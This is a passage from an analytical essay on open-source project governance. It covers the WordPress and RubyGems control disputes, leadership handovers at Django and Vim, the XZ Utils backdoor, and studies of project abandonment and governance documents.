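Mullenweg at first owned both the source code and the trademark, according to Courthouse News' *WPEngine dodges most of dismissal bid in WordPress licensing fight* (2025). In 2010 Automattic transferred the trademark to a non-profit, the WordPress Foundation, and received an exclusive licence to use it commercially. Mullenweg still has a powerful position in every part of the arrangement:

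| What | Who owns it | Mullenweg's position |
|---|---|---|
| The WordPress code | Its contributors, under a licence that lets anyone copy it | Project leader with the final say |
| WordPress.org | Mullenweg personally | Owner |
| The WordPress trademark | The WordPress Foundation | One of its three directors |
| Automattic | Its shareholders | Chief executive with, by his own account in 2024, 84% of the votes |

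### The demand on WP Engine

WP Engine has sold WordPress hosting since 2010, competing with Automattic. The two companies were once friendly. Automattic invested in WP Engine in 2011, and Mullenweg spoke at WP Engine's conference in 2023.

In September 2024 Automattic asked WP Engine for 8% of its revenue in return for the right to use the WordPress trademark. WP Engine could pay this as a royalty or spend it on employees who would work on WordPress. *Automattic vs. WP Engine* (Tsai, 2024) excerpts a letter from WP Engine's lawyers, who alleged that Automattic's chief financial officer, Mark Davies, threatened to "go to war" if the company refused. They also wrote that Mullenweg had prepared slides attacking WP Engine and would show them at a WordPress conference unless it paid. WP Engine didn't pay, and Mullenweg gave the speech on 20 September. He then called the company "a cancer to WordPress"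 in a blog post.

Many open-source developers would recognise Mullenweg's complaint that WP Engine contributed little to the software it profited from. By his count, the two companies had similar revenues, but Automattic gave WordPress about 3,900 hours of work a week and WP Engine gave 40. If every host behaved like WP Engine, nobody would pay for the software they all depended on. He also accused WP Engine of saving money on storage by switching off the feature that keeps old versions of a page, and so selling customers an inferior product as WordPress. Finally, he said the company's name and advertising had led people, including his mother, to think it was official.

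His critics replied that the licence lets companies profit from WordPress without giving anything back. The foundation's trademark policy had allowed anyone to use the letters "WP", and the foundation changed the wording only after the quarrel began. The royalty would also have gone to Automattic, a competitor, rather than to the foundation.

The complaint about free-riding seems to me a fair description of the problem, but contributors had not agreed to the remedy.

 

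### The cut-off and the plugin

On 25 September Mullenweg blocked WP Engine from WordPress.org. WP Engine's customers could no longer update their plugins in the usual way, even to get security fixes. Mullenweg restored access two days later, but only until 1 October, to give the company time to build a replacement. WP Engine introduced its own update system on 30 September and sued Mullenweg and Automattic on 2 October, according to its *Ensuring Stability and Security*. Mullenweg argued in court that he had "no obligation to provide" WordPress.org's resources to the company (Roth 2024, *WordPress cofounder asks court to dismiss WP Engine's lawsuit*).

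Many of Mullenweg's employees disagreed with him. He offered $30,000 or six months' salary, whichever was higher, to anyone who wanted to leave, and 159 people, about 8% of the staff, accepted. They included Josepha Haden Chomphosy, the executive director of the WordPress project. In Hirschman's terms, Mullenweg's payments for exit reduced voice, because the people most likely to argue with him had left.

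On 12 October Mullenweg took over the WordPress.org listing of Advanced Custom Fields, a plugin owned by WP Engine and used by about two million sites. He renamed it Secure Custom Fields, said the change was needed to fix a security problem, and removed WP Engine's advertising for the paid version. The licence allowed him to fork the plugin, but developers who fork a project normally have to persuade its users to switch, as the io.js group did. Mullenweg kept the old listing, so sites that updated from WordPress.org received his version without their owners choosing it.

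### The injunction, the closed accounts and FAIR

On 10 December 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ordered Mullenweg and Automattic to restore the access to WordPress.org that WP Engine had on 20 September (TechRadar, *Court orders WordPress parent company to stop blocking WP Engine access*). They also had to return the plugin's listing and remove a list of WP Engine's customers from a website that tracked departures from the company. The judge found that WP Engine would probably prove that they had interfered with its contracts. The temporary order was meant to prevent harm before a trial, and Automattic stressed that it did not decide the case.

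Later that month Joost de Valk, who created a popular WordPress plugin, publicly questioned whether one person should control the project. He offered to help lead its next release, and Karim Marucchi, the head of a web agency, supported him. In January 2025 Mullenweg closed the WordPress.org accounts of both men and three other critics. He said he was encouraging them to start a fork, although some of the five had never proposed one.

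That month Automattic also cut its work on WordPress to about 45 hours a week, to match WP Engine's contribution, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. It reversed the decision in May. Mullenweg had been right that the project depended heavily on Automattic, but that dependence also let him slow the project down during a private dispute.

In June 2025 a group of WordPress developers launched FAIR (Federated and Independent Repositories), with the Linux Foundation as host. Sites that install FAIR's plugin can get updates from servers run by various organisations. Developers sign their packages with cryptographic keys, which identify the developer wherever the package is stored. A developer could therefore change servers without losing users, and it would be harder for a server's owner to pass off a fork as the original, as happened with Advanced Custom Fields. But site owners have to install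 FAIR themselves, whereas WordPress.org is built into WordPress.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

In September 2025 Martínez-Olguín dismissed WP Engine's claims of attempted extortion and monopoly, but let other claims proceed, including defamation and interference with its business. In *Legal Win* (2025), a post on his blog ma.tt, Mullenweg called the decision a win for "all open source maintainers and contributors". The next month Automattic countersued for trademark infringement.

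WP Engine claimed in February 2026 that Automattic's internal documents named at least ten other companies that it might ask for royalties, according to webhosting.today's *WP Engine claims Automattic planned royalty fees* (2026). If so, Mullenweg may have wanted all large hosts to pay their share, which fits his argument about free-riding. The royalties would also have given Automattic an income from many of its competitors.

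WP Engine's lawyers have since sought to dissolve the WordPress Foundation, according to webhosting.today's *WP Engine counsel seeks WordPress Foundation dissolution as WordCamp Europe opens* (2026). Mullenweg described their campaign as "paperclip-maximizing legal torture".

On 24 September 2026 a judge revived WP Engine's antitrust claims, which could triple any damages awarded on them. Automattic also won on seven points, according to Montti (2026) in *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*. WP Engine had meanwhile accused Mullenweg of letting messages disappear when he was obliged to keep them, and asked the court to throw out Automattic's trademark claims as a punishment. At a hearing on 7 October the judge leaned towards refusing. According to *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026), he thought a post by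 Mullenweg about disappearing messages was "admittedly problematic", but he had not seen enough to find that anyone destroyed evidence. The main questions, including who is right about the trademark, had not yet gone to trial.

### A board without the votes

On 9 September 2026 the other three directors on Automattic's board outvoted Mullenweg and put him on paid leave. They made Davies, the finance chief from the 2024 talks, interim chief executive. Mullenweg was back in charge after 33 hours and 20 minutes. Two of the three directors resigned, and he removed the third and dismissed Davies. The four new directors included a science-fiction novelist and two founders of a defunct social app (Dina, 2026, *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg*).

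Nobody has publicly explained the board's vote or how Mullenweg reversed it. A person familiar with BlackRock's investment in Automattic told Roytburg that the reversal "makes no sense to us". The most likely explanation is that he controls 84% of the shareholder votes, which would normally let him replace the directors. If that is right, the board could advise or embarrass him, but any vote to remove him would last only as long as he allowed.

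### How Ruby Central took over RubyGems

The RubyGems dispute did not centre on a single ruler. People who program in Ruby share code in packages called gems. A tool called RubyGems installs them, and another, Bundler, works out which versions a program needs. Nearly everyone downloads gems from one server, RubyGems.org.

Ruby Central, a non-profit founded in 2001 to run conferences, had long helped to pay for that server, while volunteers did most of the work. In 2021 Ruby Central merged with Ruby Together, an organisation that the Bundler developer André Arko had set up to pay maintainers. Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, found nothing in the merger agreement that gave Ruby Central control of the RubyGems and Bundler projects.

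On 9 September 2025 the maintainer Hiroshi Shibata, at Ruby Central's request, removed his colleagues Arko, Samuel Giddins and Martin Emde as owners of the projects' GitHub account. He also made Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, an owner. After protests, Shibata restored his colleagues' access on 15 September. Emde said that he and the others were asked "not to seek revenge", although any of them could then have removed Haught.

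Emde had meanwhile drafted rules for governing the projects, and on 18 September Haught called them "a great start". Ruby Central's board met the same day and decided to take away Arko's and Giddins's access. Haught carried this out by removing four people from the account. He had meant only to reduce their permissions, but the step he took on GitHub expelled them, and they could return only by accepting a new invitation. When another maintainer invited Emde back, Shibata cancelled the invitation within 15 minutes because Ruby Central feared that Emde would readmit the others.

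By the 24th, all six of the most prominent maintainers had lost or given up their access. They included David Rodríguez, Bundler's most prolific contributor, who declined to come back even though Ruby Central had wanted to keep him.

Much of this detail comes from *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026). Its author, Richard Schneeman, joined Ruby Central's open-source committee after the events and worked from access logs and interviews. Ellen Dash, one of the six, had written that everyone except Haught and Shibata was removed on 9 September, but the logs suggest that the first round of removals was narrower. Outsiders can't check either account because GitHub shows people's roles only to insiders.

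### Security, money or a rival tool

Ruby Central said it acted to protect the server, and it had a reasonable case. Some of the GitHub permissions that controlled the code also let people change the live service, and Ruby Central had no written procedure for removing anyone. Arko and Giddins were leaving paid roles at Ruby Central and had just launched rv, a tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. Arko had also offered to do on-call work without pay in exchange for the server's access logs, which contained personal information, though he says he wanted only data about companies. Schneeman reports that Arko later offered to leave quietly in return for a licence to resell the logs.

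The maintainers replied that they had run the projects for more than ten years and that Ruby Central had broken the projects' written policies. Arko told Brockmeier that if Ruby Central needed private copies of the code, "The 'Fork' button has been there the whole time". The security argument also looked weaker on 30 September, when Arko revealed that he could still get into the server's Amazon account. Ruby Central had overlooked this access, which was far more sensitive than the code access it had taken away from several trusted maintainers.

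Critics suspected that money was the real reason for the takeover. Ruby Central had lost $250,000 in sponsorship from the software company Sidekiq, which objected to a conference speaker, and it needed its other sponsors. Drapper alleged in *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover* that the e-commerce company Shopify had demanded the takeover. Ruby Central denied it, and a former Shopify employee said that colleagues at Shopify had denied it too.

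The evidence is mixed on whether funding pressure led to Arko's removal. Haught was already writing about "accelerating removing André" on 26 August, before the conference where the pressure supposedly began. But Freedom Dumlao, a board member, wrote that Ruby Central faced a deadline to put controls in place or lose funding. Haught may well have wanted Arko out anyway and hurried because of the deadline.

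### Matsumoto steps in

On 17 October 2025, Yukihiro "Matz" Matsumoto, the creator of Ruby, announced that he and the Ruby core team would take over the RubyGems and Bundler code. He promised to work closely with Ruby Central and kept the existing licences. Cureton wrote in *Ruby Central Statement on RubyGems & Bundler* that Ruby Central would "continue to own and operate" the server.

Nobody had consulted the removed maintainers, but Emde told Brockmeier he believed that Matsumoto "would make the right decision" if he knew the details. Nine days later, in Arko (2025), *We want to move Ruby forward*, all six offered to give Matsumoto their remaining rights if they first reached a legal settlement with Ruby Central. Those rights included the Bundler name, for which they had trademark applications in the United States, the European Union and Japan. They still thought Ruby Central had acted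 without any right, but they were ready to leave the projects altogether so that the code and the name could be in one place.

Mike McQuaid, who had tried to mediate, called the handover "the best outcome that was actually attainable" (Gooding, 2025, *Ruby Core Team Assumes Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler*). However, *Hostile takeover of RubyGems my thoughts* describes no longer trusting Matsumoto to hold people to written rules. That criticism is fair, because Matsumoto accepted repositories whose ownership was in dispute and did not rule on how Ruby Central had obtained them.

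The dispute continued after the handover settled who would run the code. According to Arko (2026), in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, Ruby Central threatened to sue him over his access to the server, and its lawyer reported him to the FBI in March 2026. Arko says that three audits found no harm. Ruby Central's board described the last audit as "inconclusive" because important logs no longer existed. In the same statement, the board admitted that it had not engaged the maintainers as it should have.

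Ruby Central then nearly ran out of money. In spring 2026 it parted with its executive director and finance chief, and its board invited the former maintainers to return. By Arko's count at the end of July, Ruby Central had lost nine of its ten open-source contributors and five of the seven directors who had approved the takeover. Arko is not neutral, but most of those departures are easy to check. Shopify had resumed its support by then. Arko and Ruby Central had still not settled, because Ruby Central wanted him to promise not to criticise it and would not make the same promise in return.

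### Keeping users and losing contributors

Forking WordPress would not have solved WP Engine's problem, because the company already had the code. It built its own update system within a week. The Ruby maintainers also started a rival server, gem.coop, which copies every gem from RubyGems.org as it appears and lets developers publish their own. Getting people to use a new address is harder. A Ruby programmer can switch to gem.coop by changing one line in a project, but millions of projects already point to RubyGems.org, and most of their owners have no reason to consider switching.

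An owner can therefore keep the users after losing the respect of many contributors, but keeping the work going is harder. Automattic could pay developers to replace those who left, while Ruby Central had little money and soon gave the code away. Neither organisation's board protected contributors, because contributors did not choose the directors. Mullenweg had the votes to replace Automattic's, and Ruby Central's choose their own successors. A judge restored WP Engine's access, but few volunteers could have afforded the lawsuit.

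Matsumoto, unlike Ruby Central's board, had people on both sides willing to hand him what they held. Being the founder doesn't fully explain this, since Mullenweg is also a founder. But Mullenweg was ruling on a competitor of his own company, while Matsumoto had no comparable business at stake and had not taken part in the takeover. Matsumoto's standing still had limits, because he could accept the code when Ruby Central offered it but did not get the server. Ruby Central can therefore still shut people out of RubyGems.org.

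## Django, Vim and XZ Utils: three ways of handing a project over

Django, Vim and XZ Utils changed hands without a fight, whereas the WordPress and RubyGems disputes were over who would control a server. Django's two leaders retired while the project was doing well, and Vim's founder died. The tired maintainer of XZ Utils gradually handed his work to a helpful volunteer who turned out to be an attacker.

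### Django's leaders retire

Django is a framework for building websites in Python. Programmers at a newspaper in Lawrence, Kansas, wrote it for their own work and released it in 2005. Two of them, Adrian Holovaty and Jacob Kaplan-Moss, became joint benevolent dictators. In 2008 the newspaper helped set up a non-profit, the Django Software Foundation, to own the trademark, so neither leader personally controlled the name the way Torvalds controls the name Linux.

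Both men stepped down on 13 January 2014. Holovaty (2014) explained in *Adrian and Jacob retiring as Django BDFLs* that Django had once taken up nearly all his free time, but he now spent his days and evenings on a sheet-music company. He thought keeping the title would be phony at best, and at worst would slow decisions and make people complacent.

In *Retiring as BDFLs* (2014), Kaplan-Moss wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last made a dictatorial decision. He also made an unusual argument for a leader, that Django got healthier whenever he withdrew. The project had gained many committers after it began to vote more and rely less on decrees, and the foundation had grown stronger after he stepped down as director. But he may have left each job when other people were ready to do it, which would produce the same pattern.

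Django's two leaders named no successor. The core team, the people with commit access, carried on as before, but within six months they missed having someone above them. Augustin (2014), in *Updating the organization of the Django Project*, wrote that the two leaders had hardly ever intervened, but without them the team had no obvious way to correct a core developer's honest mistake. He added that a lack of formal structure merely hid who had power, and that it let the most active contributors take on everything until they burned out.

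Augustin proposed that the core team elect a technical board. The plan took three months to prepare and passed with 16 votes in favour, including Kaplan-Moss's. Apparently even a leader who almost never makes a decision can be useful, because everyone knows that someone has the power to make one.

### Why Django dissolved its core team

By 2018 about 40 people had commit access to Django, and many of them no longer used it. The foundation had been paying contractors, called Django Fellows, since 2014, and they did most of the merging. James Bennett, a committer since 2007, argued in *Core no more* that the core team had kept its prestige but no longer did most of its former work. Potential contributors compared themselves with the team and decided they weren't good enough, and Django was not recruiting enough people to replace those who became inactive.

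Bennett (2018) also worried in *DEP 0010* about how much power one person could accumulate. At least once, one person other than the two BDFLs had held commit access, permission to publish releases, the private key for security reports, full control of the web servers, and seats on both the technical board and the foundation's board. Django no longer had a dictator, but no rule stopped a volunteer from accumulating the same powers one at a time.

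Bennett's plan needed the votes of four-fifths of the core team, whose members would lose their commit access if it passed. They accepted it, and it took effect in 2020. The Django Software Foundation's *New governance model for the Django project* describes the new roles. "Mergers" accept changes proposed by others, and "Releasers" publish new versions. Most decisions come from public discussion, and the technical board, later renamed the Steering Council, decides when discussion doesn't settle a question. The foundation's individual members now elect the technical board, which raised the number of potential voters from about 50 to nearly 200.

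The larger electorate did not produce more leaders. The Django Software Foundation's *Django 5.x Steering Council Election Results* shows that 74 of 268 eligible members voted in the 2023 election, and that there were too few candidates to fill the seats, so all four won automatically. By the end of October 2024, two of the four had resigned to force an early election. The council had been willing to break ties, but its members disagreed about whether to set a direction for the software as well. In *Django's technical governance challenges, and opportunities* (2024), the foundation's board admitted that Django had "no functioning technical governance". It called this an existential threat, though a slow one, and regretted not having stepped in sooner.

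Barry Warsaw had warned Python's developers that a committee might leave things as they were, and Django's experience supports that warning better than Python's does. The threat to Django was presumably slow because its paid Fellows could go on merging changes and publishing releases without a council. The Django Software Foundation's appeal for candidates also worked. Its *Django 6.x Steering Council Candidates* (2024) lists 12 people who stood that December.

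### Vim and the missing administrator

Bram Moolenaar maintained the text editor Vim for more than 30 years. On 5 August 2023, Lakshmanan asked the other developers whether anyone had heard from Moolenaar in the past month (*Where is Bram?*, 2023). One guessed that he was in Africa again. About seven hours after Lakshmanan asked, somebody posted a link to the family's announcement that Moolenaar had died.

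Three other developers could still commit code, but none of them could administer the project's GitHub account, because Moolenaar had been its only owner. According to LWN's *The state of Vim*, contributors first tried GitHub's procedure for users who have died, but gave up when they realised that it would lead GitHub to deactivate his account. His family wanted to keep the account, and used it to give the contributors the rights they needed. Brabandt (2023), in *The future of the Vim project*, reported on 9 August that he and Ken Takata were now administrators.

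Christian Brabandt then had to find out who controlled everything else:

| What | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The vim.org address | Stefan Zehl managed it, but the registered owner had died the year before | Zehl could keep it running |
| The website | An outside host that had stopped providing support | Volunteers moved it to another host |
| The mailing lists | Moolenaar owned them all, and others helped manage two | The other managers kept those two going |
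| The download server | Brabandt had no password and asked the family for one | He later retired the server |
| Patches emailed privately to Moolenaar | Moolenaar | Brabandt asked contributors what they had sent |

Lakshmanan also listed the 14 jobs he could remember Moolenaar doing, from fixing security holes to posting news on the website.

Brabandt took over without a vote. He had contributed since 2006, and Moolenaar had already made him a co-maintainer. On the day of the news he said he would carry on and hoped others would too. He invited four more people to join the project. At first he accepted only bug fixes and other clear improvements, asking the others to approve changes to the main code. They released Vim 9.1 on 2 January 2024 and dedicated it to Moolenaar.

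Brabandt denies that he is the new benevolent dictator, although he merges most changes. He told a conference in November 2024 that the other maintainers preferred to leave the merging to him, and that Yegappan Lakshmanan had taken over while he was on holiday.

### What the Neovim fork had changed

Vim's dependence on one man had already caused a fork. Thiago de Arruda had worked hard on a patch that would let Vim do several things at once, but it was not accepted. In February 2014 he announced a fork called Neovim, which would reorganise the code and add features like the one in his patch.

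Viola (2014) began a thread with *Neovim*, and Moolenaar replied that the proposal would be "an awful lot of work" and asked what users would gain. Jan Larres, another participant, thought Moolenaar did a great job with the time he had but was a bottleneck, because every patch had to go through him. Someone else answered that almost nobody but Moolenaar understood the code well enough to judge a large change. Neovim's own early description was sympathetic to him on this point, explaining that as the only maintainer he had to be extra careful because he would be responsible for any code he merged.

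Neovim lasted, and competition from it seems to have made Vim develop faster, as LWN's *Vim 8.0 released* (2016) observed. It also helped when Moolenaar died. Dominique Pellé, one of the developers Brabandt invited, pointed out that Neovim had shown that other people could make deep changes to Moolenaar's code. Brabandt planned to move towards Neovim's way of working. If nobody had taken over Vim, its users could have switched to a very similar editor with active maintainers. But the fork may also have drawn away some of Vim's possible successors, since the people keenest to change the code had somewhere else to go.

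### How Jia Tan earned trust

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. Few computer users have heard of it, but many versions of Linux include it, and on some of them the program that handles remote logins loads part of it. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008 and maintained the tools as an unpaid hobby.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from emails and code records. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch. More patches followed, and they still look fine. In April 2022 "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already merged four of them. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether a related project still had a maintainer.

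Collin apologised for being slow. In June he explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar told Collin he was choking his own project and asked why he was waiting to change maintainer. Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health, then suggested that Collin hand over part of his work. Kumar's and Ens's email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data, so the two were probably invented to push Collin towards Tan.

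Collin gave up his authority gradually:

| Date | What Tan had gained |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| October 2022 | Membership of the project's GitHub organisation |
| November 2022 | A shared address for bug reports |
| December 2022 | Commit access |
| March 2023 | The ability to publish releases |
| January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |
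| February 2024 | Tan published a version containing the backdoor |

The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

### What Collin could check

Collin could read Tan's patches and check whether they worked, and he could see that Tan answered questions and stayed involved month after month. He couldn't tell who Tan was, what Tan wanted, or whether the people complaining knew one another.

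Collin might have noticed that Kumar and Ens had no history in the project, but real users often write for the first time when they're annoyed. Kumar and Ens were ruder than Larres had been about Moolenaar in 2014, but they described the same problem, and Collin agreed with them. He had written in May that his resources were too limited and that something had to change.

Karl Fogel and Eric Raymond both describe trust as something contributors earn through visible work, and Tan's good work was also real. This method is weak because Tan had every reason to behave well until the access was worth abusing. Two years of good patches were strong evidence of skill and patience but little evidence of honesty, since a patient attacker would have produced much the same record as an honest volunteer.

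Once Tan was a maintainer, warnings about the code went to the person who would plant the backdoor. In March 2023 Tan arranged for Google's automatic testing service to send Tan its bug reports. A year later, testers of Red Hat's versions of Linux began to see errors caused by the backdoor, and Tan published a fix that hid them. That same March, accounts with new names urged Debian to adopt the latest release.

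### How an outsider noticed

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, privately warned Debian and other distributors on 28 March 2024, and made the warning public the next day. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* notes that Freund made clear he was not a security researcher.

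The backdoored versions had been public for about five weeks and had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but had not spread widely. Freund's discovery is a good argument for open source in one respect, because an outsider could examine the software without asking permission. But he wasn't checking on Tan, and it would be rash to rely on someone investigating a half-second delay next time.

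*Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2026) defines a supply chain attack as the malicious alteration of trusted software before delivery. Attackers usually do this by getting bad code past a maintainer. In XZ Utils, as O'Reilly puts it, they managed to insert a corrupt maintainer.

### Warning, choice and reversal

| | Django | Vim | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Kaplan-Moss had thought about leaving for at least a year | None beyond a month of silence | Collin discussed a change for months |
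| Who chose the successor | The core team, and later the foundation's members | Moolenaar in part, then his family and the remaining developers | Collin, under pressure |
| What they could judge | Years of public work | About 17 years of public work | Eight months of patches before Collin called Tan a co-maintainer |
| Who could reverse the choice | Voters, at the next election | Nobody formally, though users could leave | Collin and the distributors |

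More warning did not make a handover safer. Moolenaar's colleagues at Vim had to improvise within days, while Collin handed over XZ Utils in small steps and watched how Tan did at each one, which is in principle the better procedure.

Brabandt wrote that he regretted never having met Moolenaar in person, so Moolenaar, like Collin, had given commit access to somebody he knew only through his work. But Brabandt had worked on Vim for 17 years, which few attackers would do, and many people in the project had worked with him and could have objected. Collin had no established co-maintainer to consult, and the people who did offer opinions were probably working with Tan.

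Much of what went wrong at XZ Utils could be reversed quickly. Collin had let Tan run the web page but still controlled the project's internet address, so he could take the page back at once. Debian returned to an older version on the day of Freund's private warning. Neither step would have undone a break-in at a company that had already installed the backdoored release.

Vim's users are still free to leave. In March 2026 DeVault, who had criticised Torvalds over AI, forked Vim because both Vim and Neovim were using AI to write code. In *A eulogy for Vim*, DeVault (2026) said it was not his place to call the new maintainers' work disrespectful to Moolenaar, who had trusted them. He called his fork Vim Classic and promised slow, quiet maintenance, which is feasible for a text editor but not for a project as large as Linux.

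### What projects have changed since

*Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared early and recent versions of the governance documents of 637 projects and found that the recent versions describe more roles and actions. A written role is useful when someone disappears, but the study examined only the documents, so it doesn't show whether people follow them.

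Vim's maintainers have made the project less likely to stall when one of them is away. Security reports now go to all of them, and Brabandt keeps records that would let the others take over his work. Lakshmanan has covered for him during a holiday, which suggests that this works for short absences. But the workload still falls heavily on Brabandt, who calls maintaining Vim a full-time job and does it unpaid alongside his paid one. He passes all donations to the charity for Ugandan children that Moolenaar founded.

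Django has found that elaborate rules also take up volunteers' time. In January 2025 its new steering council wrote in *Hello from the new Steering Council* that the formal voting process "has not been working" and suspended it wherever members clearly agreed. The council's review of that year called Bennett's rules well meant but too cumbersome for a mostly volunteer organisation. By then the council was meeting at least monthly, so it was working again. In April 2026 it proposed a shorter set of rules in *New Technical Governance* and hoped to have them in force by July. A Django Software Foundation guide lists them as still pending.

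Eugen Rochko, who founded the social network Mastodon, gave up running it in November 2025. In *The Peaceful Transfer of Power in Open Source Projects*, Eden praised him for admitting that the pressure had worn on him and that he might have held the project back. A reader replied that Mastodon had also paid Rochko for his earlier years of work, which is very rare. Such payments may make handovers easier, because a founder who expects to be paid on leaving has less reason to stay until he is exhausted, though one case can't show how much the money mattered.

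Django's older decision to pay its Fellows is probably the change most relevant to a project in Collin's position. Their pay is now the largest item the foundation funds. The Fellows share the routine work, so no single volunteer has to do it all, and the foundation presumably knows who they are. Under Bennett's rules, a Merger also needs someone else's approval before merging a small change of their own. Tan faced no such rule and could write, merge and publish code alone.

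A patient attacker could get around even that rule. Any member of Django's review team can give the approval, and an active contributor can join the team with one existing member's support. An attacker who became a Merger under one invented identity could therefore use a second to approve the first one's work, much as Kumar and Ens vouched for Tan.

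## What studies of many projects show

Python, Linux, Django and Vim are well known partly because they lasted, so judging benevolent dictators by them risks survivorship bias, or overlooking the projects that died. If 1,000 founders each ran a project alone and 990 of the projects died, the other ten would look like successes for one-person rule. Even XZ Utils, where the handover went badly wrong, is famous only because so many computers relied on it.

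Researchers can reduce this bias by using a fixed rule to choose a large group of projects and counting the failures. They seldom remove it completely, because a project usually has to reach a certain size or age before anyone studies it.

### When the main developers leave

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, measured how often popular projects lose everyone they depend on. They started with the 500 GitHub projects that had the most stars (user endorsements) in each of six programming languages. They excluded projects that had an incomplete early history, had less than two years of work, were not software, or carried a notice saying nobody maintained them, which left 1,932.

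The researchers estimated each project's bus factor, the size of the smallest group of people who were the main authors of at least half the files. To identify main authors, they used a program to estimate who knew each file best, based on who had created it and who had changed it. The group was one person in 57% of the projects and two people in another 25%. The researchers repeated the calculation for each year of a project's life. They counted a project as abandoned if everyone in the group had stopped contributing for at least a year, and as a survivor if someone new later did enough work to join the group.

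By this measure 315 projects (16%) lost all their main developers, and 128 of those (41%) survived. The rest, which did not replace their main developers, made up roughly one in ten of the popular projects studied. In 86% of the surviving projects a single person took over, as Christian Brabandt largely did at Vim. About half of the surviving projects relied entirely on people who had contributed before the loss. The researchers measured who wrote the code, so the figures don't show whether the new developers shared decisions with anyone.

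Avelino and colleagues also emailed the rescuers, and 33 replied. Their most common motive was that they used the software themselves. One respondent thought the worry was misplaced, since people who need a feature can always write it or fork the project. The researchers answered that 59% of the abandoned projects had failed to attract a new main developer, although the licence let anyone try.

The 41% survival rate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the researchers had already excluded projects whose developers had declared them dead. They also measured a developer's absence against the latest change by anybody, a rule that, taken literally, misses a project where all work stops on the day its only developer leaves. The rate may also be too low, because the researchers followed the original repositories, so a project that continued as a fork would look dead.

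Some of the missing developers also come back. When the researchers tested their one-year limit, they found that 18% of main developers had at some point stopped contributing for more than a year and then returned. *Myth* (2024), whose full title rejects the idea that losing core developers is a critical issue, cites an earlier study of 18 projects in which 45% of core developers stopped for at least a year. Those who stopped had a 35% to 55% chance of returning.

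A measure based on files also misses a leader's work besides programming. For *Invisible Labor*, Lange, Gibson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 contributors about such work and about what happens when leaders leave. They concluded that mentoring, organising and answering users keep contributors in a project and give it legitimacy, though GitHub records none of this as a contribution to the code. Vim's developers found this out after Bram Moolenaar died. The interviews can't show how often a departure ends a project. Only 19 of the 274 people contacted were interviewed, and the researchers chose projects with grants, which are probably sturdier than most.

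### What projects write down

Noori and colleagues showed that projects' governance documents describe more roles and actions over time, and they also measured the size of the change. Many GitHub projects keep their rules in a file named GOVERNANCE.md, and GitHub saves every old version. The researchers compared the first and latest versions for 637 projects, up to 2022. A program split each file into individual rules and identified who acts and what they do. If a rule requires a technical committee to ratify a plan, the role is the committee and the action is ratifying. The researchers sorted the roles into 20 categories and the actions into seven.

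Their first measure, the count K, is the number of categories that appear in at least two rules. Their second is entropy, which shows how evenly the rules are spread over the categories:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the rules that falls in one category, and the sum runs over all the categories. Take an imaginary project whose file always has eight rules:

| Version | Maintainers | Contributors | Reviewers | Steering committee | K | H (bits) |
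|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |

In version A the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is H = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81. Version B covers the same two roles more evenly, which raises the entropy but not the number of roles. Version C adds two roles and raises both.

The real changes were much smaller than the step from A to C:

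| Average per project | First version | Latest version | Change | Change with equal numbers of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of role (K) | 3.46 | 3.95 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
| Kinds of action (K) | 3.86 | 4.46 | +0.60 | +0.23 |
| Entropy of roles (H) | 1.78 | 1.87 | +0.09 | – |
| Entropy of actions (H) | 1.91 | 1.98 | +0.07 | – |

On average, projects added about 0.5 kinds of role. More than half of that increase came from longer files, since it shrank to 0.22 when the researchers drew the same number of rules from both versions. The entropy of roles rose by about half the difference between versions A and B. Rules about oversight bodies grew from 1.6% to 2.7% of the total. Rules about the project leader fell from 2.2% to 1.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. So there is no clear evidence in the files that projects removed their leaders from the rules as they added committees.

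For more than half of the 637 projects, the first and latest versions of the files date from the same day. Only 279 projects changed their files over a longer period. The average number of roles is based on 244 projects, and the average entropy of roles on 169. The sample also leaves out founders who never wrote down any rules.

A more serious problem, which Noori and colleagues acknowledge, is that written rules don't always match what projects do. Django's council stopped functioning in 2024 despite its detailed rules. Guido van Rossum nearly always followed the consensus of Python's contributors, although no rule required him to. The two measures also count all rules equally, so a rule that lets the leader overrule every committee counts the same as one that tells committee chairs to publish their minutes.

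### How Debian replaced appointed leaders with elected ones

O'Mahony and Ferraro's *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007) traces 13 years of Debian, the version of Linux with a written constitution, to show how people in one project used their rules. It draws on 48 interviews and 17,317 mailing-list messages. O'Mahony and Ferraro chose Debian partly because it had lasted and had changed leaders often, so the case shows how a project can change leaders successfully but not how often such changes fail.

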